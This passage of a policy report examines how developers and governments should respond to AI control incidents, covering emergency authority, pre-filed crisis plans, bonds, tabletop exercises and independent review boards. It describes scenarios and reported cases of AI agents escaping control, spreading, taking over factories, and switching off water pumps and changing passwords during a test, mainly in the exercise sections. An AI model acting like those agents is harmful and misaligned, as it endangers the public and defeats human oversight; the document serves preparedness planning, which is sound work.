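Supporters of private emergency authority argue that developers can act faster than officials and have more expertise. An official who must approve every step but does not understand the logs will probably approve whatever the developer suggests, as the Coast Guard at first did with BP. Requiring approval would then delay the response without providing a real check on the developer.

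Critics reply that nobody elected the developer, even though its decision might determine which hospital loses its software first. The developer may also favour the option that limits its own liability. Involving the government does not solve these problems if the public cannot see what was agreed. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as a national security responsibility and not a private business decision. That argument is even stronger once an incident has reached the public.

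The best argument for letting developers act without an official answer is that waiting is also a decision. A company that leaves its agents running overnight because no official answered is imposing a risk on people who had no say in that decision. A developer that pauses its agents is not taking over a public power, because any business may close its own service.

This argument justifies what a developer does to its own systems, but not much beyond them. The critics also have a good answer on speed, which is that public agencies are slow partly because nobody has paid for them to be fast. Each emergency that a company handles well makes that spending look less urgent, so the company could become the permanent responder without any law giving it the job.

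Strict limits would answer much of this objection. The developer should hand over control as soon as a competent official is ready to take it. Any emergency step that restricts other people should lapse after 24 hours unless those people or an official renew it. The pause on the agents should continue, because letting it lapse would let them resume. The developer should also publish its reasons and, like the shipowner in 1910, pay for the damage its emergency steps cause. Someone else should then check its account. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work.

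### Decisions agreed in advance

Companies and governments can make some of these decisions before an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority keep a registry of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for these crises, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

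A developer might plan to shut down a model within 30 minutes if its agents enter a hospital network. An ambulance service might plan to use the same model whenever its own systems fail. Each plan is sensible on its own, but an incident that triggered both would leave the ambulance service without its own systems or its backup. Someone who compared the plans before an incident could spot this conflict.

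Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a climate disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. With a registry, companies still would not know exactly where the danger lies, but each would know what the others intended to do. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI yet. The plans could help an attacker, so access to the details would have to be restricted, as Mengesha suggests.

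Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends that governments draft agreements in calm times and leave them dormant until a crisis. It cites as precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to the amendment. For AI, drafters would set the scope and main duties early, let states choose the parts that fit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse.

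Kigali is good evidence that a ready draft speeds up diplomacy, but those negotiations took years and an AI incident may last a weekend. A dormant agreement would help in that time only if governments had already approved its most urgent parts. These should include consent to share logs and a rule for deciding whose order takes precedence.

### Keeping a costly promise

A company that files a plan in a year without incidents may regret it when an event triggers the plan. Pausing a model costs the company money immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their commitments vague because it helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. One proposed remedy is a bond or insurance arrangement that a company forfeits if it fails to act.

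If the company cares only about money, it will keep its promise when

p × B > C

The bond gives the company a financial reason to keep its promise to pause only if the size of the bond, multiplied by the chance that somebody proves the company broke its promise, exceeds the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause costs $40 million and the chance of proof is 30%. A $100 million bond is too small, because the expected loss is only $30 million. The bond would have to exceed about $133 million. Better monitoring would reduce the bond needed. If an independent monitor could read the company's logs and raised the chance of proof to 80%, any bond above $50 million would be enough.

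The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act look weak by this measure. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum fine. Not all of that would be profit, and defying the government would have other consequences, but a fine tied to revenue would be harder to ignore.

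It is safer still to take the decision away from people who would lose money by stopping. Companies could use an automatic stop, an independent officer, or a cloud provider with standing instructions to cut the agents off when an agreed alarm sounds. Regulators should not punish an honest false alarm, or companies will set their triggers too high.

Competing companies will still be tempted to add exceptions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without them. Whether or not that exception makes sense for new models, it should not apply in emergencies. For example, a company whose agents are inside a hospital's network has to stop them regardless of what its competitors are doing.

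## Rehearsing the joint response and judging whether it would work

A plan can list the right officials and still fail because a phone number is out of date. The easiest way to find such problems is an exercise, meaning a rehearsal with an invented emergency. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do together in a room. In a functional exercise, they respond from their normal desks, using real phone calls and forms, while exercise staff send them invented events. The best-documented AI exercises so far have all been tabletops.

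### What has been tried

CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyberattack, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA wanted to see what the participants would share with one another and where their response plans were weak. It held a second exercise, about an incident in financial services, in San Francisco that September, and used both to write its January 2025 AI playbook.

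The 2024 scenario covered incidents that put an AI system or systems connected to it at risk. The AI was mainly a target, as in the playbook, so the players in Reston practised for something quite different from the Hugging Face break-in. CISA has since lost much of what it learned. CyberScoop reported that by early 2026 the agency had effectively closed the division that worked with businesses and state governments.

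RAND, an American research organisation, has come closer to rehearsing a control incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

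The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving on Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A joint command could take those steps before knowing the cause.

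The players also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they doubted that the government could do it and had no list of which ones to shut down. Their doubt is limited evidence about whether a shutdown is possible, because RAND lists no AI developers, utility operators or state responders, who would know best, among the 50 participants. Of those participants, 17 were current or former federal officials and 33 were analysts. The format is good at revealing what officials don't know, and it is easy to repeat. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten more exercises with 119 participants, this time about an AI-generated virus.

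RAND's European branch ran similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, government-backed model for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. Both problems occurred in real incidents later that summer.

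Developers rehearse too, but mostly in private. In October 2026 NDTV, relaying an Axios report, described executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately discussing how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophe. One of their scenarios is a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but did not say who takes part or what they have found, so outsiders can't tell whether any exercise has included a public agency.

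NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 people for talks, a panel and group discussions, but it didn't include an exercise. ExecutiveGov reported that participants discussed holding tabletop exercises on AI agent failures. NIST's planned community on incident management could run some, MeriTalk reported, though NIST has set no deadlines.

### Designing an exercise that reaches overload

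The responders never ran out of people in these exercises because no participant actually deployed any. To create an overload, the organisers should first find out how many incidents the real responders can handle, then give them at least twice as many.

Without warning, the organisers should remove an agency that the players expect to take part. In the US, CISA is the obvious choice, given its furloughs in March and its absence from the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that leaving CISA out could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. The agency should stay missing for a day or two so that the players cannot solve the problem by waiting.

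The organisers should also suspend the players' usual communication accounts, and any AI tools they rely on, for a few hours to see who can still reach whom. If the organisers only announce that email has failed, people will say "we'd use the backup" and move on.

The exercise should include a second incident, with a different cause, that begins when the first has left no experts available. Its timing matters more than its size, because it is easy to staff four crews on the first morning but very hard by the second night.

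The players need to be the people who would make the decisions in a real incident. If a governor's office sends a junior aide who has to guess what the governor would do, the exercise tests the aide's guesses. The official who can declare an emergency should fill in the real form, marked "exercise". The developer should send someone who can stop a model without asking for approval.

When the players get stuck, the staff should let the clock run and record why they got stuck. An exercise in which everyone succeeds has probably stopped too early. Organisers find it difficult to let players struggle, because senior people have given up their weekend and nobody wants to embarrass them.

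A realistic exercise can also cause a real incident, as when Anthropic's test sent Philadelphia police a false tip. Every exercise message should therefore begin with the word "exercise", and none should go to a public emergency line. The players should agree on a code word that stops the exercise, and nobody should touch a working control system. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA lets developers use AI to attack their own safeguards only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA. Exercises should follow the same rule, and a person with a script can play the agent.

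### A 72-hour exercise with 40 utilities

Suppose a developer is testing agents by having them cut the electricity use of a simulated waterworks. Some of the agents get onto the internet and find real pumps, which 40 small water utilities in one state control through the same remote-access service. The agents switch pumps off and, at some utilities, also change passwords and controller settings. Water pressure drops. The developer stops the agents within two hours, but the pumps stay off.

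The state has ten crews. Each can help one utility at a time, and each job takes 24 hours. A neighbouring state can lend up to eight more crews, which start work 24 hours after someone signs a request.

The exercise staff know two things that the players don't. First, the agents changed only the pumps' schedules at 16 of the utilities, so the developer's engineers could talk an operator at each one through the repair by phone, but the other 24 each need a crew. Second, at hour 30, criminals with no connection to the agents will attack a group of hospitals, which will need four of the state's crews for a day.

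The state's crews leave at hour 6 and finish their first ten jobs at hour 30. Four crews then go to the hospitals, and the other six restore six more utilities by hour 54. A job that starts after that can't finish by hour 72, so the state alone restores 16 utilities. The table shows how other choices change the result, assuming the players sort the utilities before the crews leave and sign any request for outside help by hour 12.

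| What the players do | Utilities restored by hour 72 |
|---|---|
| Use only the state's crews | 16 |
| Borrow five crews | 21 |
| Use the developer's logs to find the 16 simple cases, and borrow nobody | 32 |
| Use the logs and borrow five crews | 37 |
| Use the logs and borrow eight crews | 40 |

In this scenario, the developer's logs help as much as all ten state crews. Deciding how many crews to borrow is harder. On Friday night, before the hospitals call, the players can work out that their own crews will restore 20 of the 24 difficult utilities by hour 54 and that they need four more crews. A careful team might ask for five. A team will restore all 40 utilities in time only if it asks for spare crews that it cannot yet justify.

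The scenario starts at 16:00 on a Friday. Each row gives the message the players receive, the decision they must make and where they are likely to get stuck.

| Hour | Message | Decision | Likely stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Fri 16:00 | A utility phones the state's duty desk: "Our pumps are off and our password doesn't work." Three more call within the hour. | Treat the calls as one incident | The duty officer records four separate faults |
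| 2, Fri 18:00 | The developer: "Our agents did this. We have stopped them. We count 31 utilities." | Name a lead agency and ask for the logs | CISA's number rings unanswered until hour 48, and the players wait for it |
| 4, Fri 20:00 | The health department: "We've heard from 22 utilities. Nine aren't on the developer's list." | Make one list of 40 | Two offices each keep their own |
| 6, Fri 22:00 | A crew leader: "Ten crews are ready. Where do we go?" | Choose ten difficult cases and start the phone repairs | Crews go to the towns whose mayors called first |
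| 10, Sat 02:00 | The neighbouring state: "We can lend eight crews. We need a signature by 04:00." | Declare an emergency and choose a number | The only person who can sign is asleep |
| 14, Sat 06:00 | No message. Staff suspend the players' email, chat and shared files for 12 hours. | Move to the backup channel | The backup numbers are in the shared files |
| 20, Sat 12:00 | A reporter: "Is the water safe to drink?" | Agree on one public warning | The state, the developer and the utilities each write their own |
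| 30, Sat 22:00 | A hospital group: "Hackers have locked our systems and we're turning ambulances away. We need four crews." | Send them, and tell the utilities that will now wait longer | Nobody is sure who can reassign a crew |
| 36, Sun 04:00 | The borrowed crews: "We're here. Who briefs us?" | Give each crew a supervisor and a task | They sit in a car park waiting for access |
| 48, Sun 16:00 | The developer: "We've fixed the flaw and want to resume testing tonight." | Refuse until an outside expert has checked | The players are tired and say yes |
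| 56, Mon 00:00 | A utility on the restored list: "The pumps have stopped again." | Recheck every utility on that list | Officials have already announced the recovery |
| 72, Mon 16:00 | Exercise staff: "Hand over to people who haven't worked this weekend." | Brief the new team | The only full account is in one person's head |

The staff send the message at hour 56 only if the crews repaired the pumps without looking for programs the agents had left behind.

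The stall at hour 2 is probably the most damaging because it delays everything after it. Players who have always called CISA will keep calling. Their agreement could say that the state takes the lead if CISA has not answered within 30 minutes, and the exercise would show whether anyone remembers this provision under pressure.

Running the exercise continuously takes six 12-hour shifts. Eight real utilities could take part while exercise staff play the other 32. If that costs too much, the organisers could run the first 14 hours live, through Friday night, and play the rest over two working days, skipping the quiet periods. The live night is worth paying for because it tests whether the person authorised to sign answers the phone at 2 a.m., which a daytime exercise can't do.

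An observer who does not work for any of the players records the times in each organisation. The scoring sheet below shows an invented run.

| Measure | 2 points | 1 point | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reaches a named official who can act | Within 30 minutes | Within 2 hours | 50 minutes | 1 |
| Every organisation has the same list of 40 utilities | By hour 6 | By hour 12 | Hour 5½ | 2 |
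| Requests that get a decision within four hours | At least 90% | At least 70% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 1 |
| Signed request for outside crews by hour 12 | Eight crews | Fewer than eight | Five crews, at hour 11 | 1 |
| Everyone acknowledges a message on the backup channel | Within 1 hour | Within 3 hours | 40 minutes | 2 |
| Utilities restored by hour 72 | 40 | 36 to 39 | 37 | 1 |
| Testing stays off until an outside expert has checked | Yes | No half mark | Yes | 2 |

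Three towns were still short of water on Monday afternoon, even though the exercise scored ten points out of 14. The organisers should therefore report the worst outcome alongside the total, and fail the whole exercise if a delay would have killed somebody. The thresholds are guesses. After the first run, each utility could replace them with its own limits, such as how many hours its storage tanks last.

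### Measures an outsider can check

An auditor or a journalist could use four of these measures in both real incidents and exercises. Each measure needs clear start and end points, or the organisation with the most to lose will choose those points itself.

| Measure | What to count | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a named official | From the first attempt until a person who can order action gives their name | A contact list with a 24-hour number on it |
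| Time to a shared list of victims | From the first report until every organisation reads back the same names | A template for the list, or an agreement to share information |
| Share of requests answered | Requests that got a yes, a no or an arrival time, divided by all requests that victims made | Automatic replies and ticket numbers |
| Time to restore essential services | From the loss of the service until users have it back and a test confirms it | An announcement that the response is over |

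For comparison, Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and Hugging Face took four days to learn whose agent had attacked it. Completing either step in an hour would be a large improvement, even if it missed the target on the scoring sheet.

The share of requests answered is the easiest measure to distort, because an agency can count only the requests it logged. An outsider should ask the victims how many times they called, including the calls they gave up on. The slowest recovery should be reported beside the average, because an average can obscure it. If 39 utilities restore water in a day and one takes two weeks, the average is about 32 hours, even though one town went without water for two weeks.

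Anyone with permission can test the first measure by phoning at night, but a few successful calls are weak evidence that the number is reliable. If an emergency number fails one call in ten, the chance that ten test calls all succeed is still about 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). For 30 calls, the chance falls to about 4%. Reaching 30 calls would take two and a half years with monthly tests but about seven months with weekly ones, which is a good reason to run short, frequent phone tests between the big exercises.

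Documents are still worth checking, because an agency with no plan or contact list will probably do badly, and the check takes ten minutes. Signed agreements, training certificates and partnership membership are useful for the same reason. But they only show that somebody prepared, possibly years ago. The October guidance recommends both drills and outside auditors, and each would be more convincing if the auditor watched the drill.

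### How 24 countries score on emergency planning

The broadest comparison of governments is Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The two highest ratings mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements" for what an indicator covers.

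Sixteen of the 24 countries have such arrangements for monitoring AI risks. Only about ten (around 40%) have them for responding to incidents, coordinating in an emergency, restoring systems and learning from what happened, so at least six countries have arrangements for monitoring but not for response. Seven have them for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises across borders, and six have them for reporting incidents and near-misses.

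These numbers probably make the countries look better prepared than they are. A government could score well for a published plan it has never rehearsed, though one that held exercises in secret would get no credit. The exercise indicator also combines three activities, so it doesn't show how many of the seven countries have held a joint exercise, and it provides little information about rehearsals within one country. The August cut-off came before the US guidance on control incidents. The sample includes only three lower-income countries, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against reading the results as a ranking. Some of the contributors, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, develop AI.

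The general pattern is still believable because it agrees with other evidence. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, headed one finding from its 2025 Athens roundtable "Response capacity exists on paper only". Public health is further ahead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to Polaris II, an exercise that the World Health Organization held with several countries in April 2026 to test how information and staff would cross borders during an outbreak. An AI exercise could start much smaller, with two countries asking one developer for the same engineer, for example.

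### Reviews after real incidents

A real incident tests a response better than any exercise, but only if someone independent works out what went wrong. AI companies largely investigate their own incidents, and critics see a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI chose which week they would look at. Government has a conflict too, because an agency reviewing its own response will rarely dwell on its failures, such as missed phone calls.

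The US used to review major cyber incidents through the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered set up in 2021 as a rough equivalent of the board that investigates air crashes. Its members were officials and security experts from industry. In April 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of the hack on its website for months, and had corrected it only after the board kept asking.

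In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone and broadband networks, according to *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026). Puri, who writes for an advocacy newsletter, also connects the dismissal to the November outages, which investigators have not linked to any attacker. The country lost an outside account of its largest telecommunications hack and a group practiced in getting such accounts from reluctant companies. It is unclear whether the board still legally exists.

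The old board had weaknesses. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, its members had other jobs, and it never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, which Biden's order had made its first subject. Two bills from autumn 2026 would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey proposed one of them in September (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would set up an independent five-member board with the power to subpoena evidence, a duty to publish its findings and an anonymous system for reporting near-misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

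The other bill, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, came on 18 November, just after the outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would put the board inside CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, would have no enforcement powers and would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

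Keeping liability out of the reviews is sensible, because engineers speak more freely when the review won't decide who pays. Placing the board inside CISA is a mistake, because CISA would be part of the response to almost any serious incident and its own slowness might need investigating. Markey's version is better on this point. Both bills focus on cyber incidents and might miss control incidents that don't involve cybersecurity.

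When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air crash, the manufacturer can send engineers, but not lawyers, to help establish the facts. The board analyses the cause without the manufacturer, so it can use the company's knowledge without letting the company decide what went wrong. Courts can't use the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages. A board investigating AI incidents could let the developer's engineers explain their logs on the same terms.

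For an AI incident, investigators would need the access to models, transcripts and staff that METR has asked for, and the freedom to choose the period they study. They would also need information from the government, including call records and when each official learned of the incident. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop noted that cloud providers, resellers and other suppliers can control technical records. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to keep evidence. A subpoena would also cover companies without such contracts.

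As with a restart, the developer's own review is enough, without a national board, unless agents reached another organisation. An independent review is essential when a public agency failed to respond. The reviewers could publish a short factual account within a month, while memories are fresh, and the full analysis later.

Each recommendation should include a responsible person, a date and a test of whether the change works. For example, Services Australia could have someone send an urgent message to its tips inbox at 2.42 a.m., the time OpenAI's email arrived, and measure how long it takes to get a call back.
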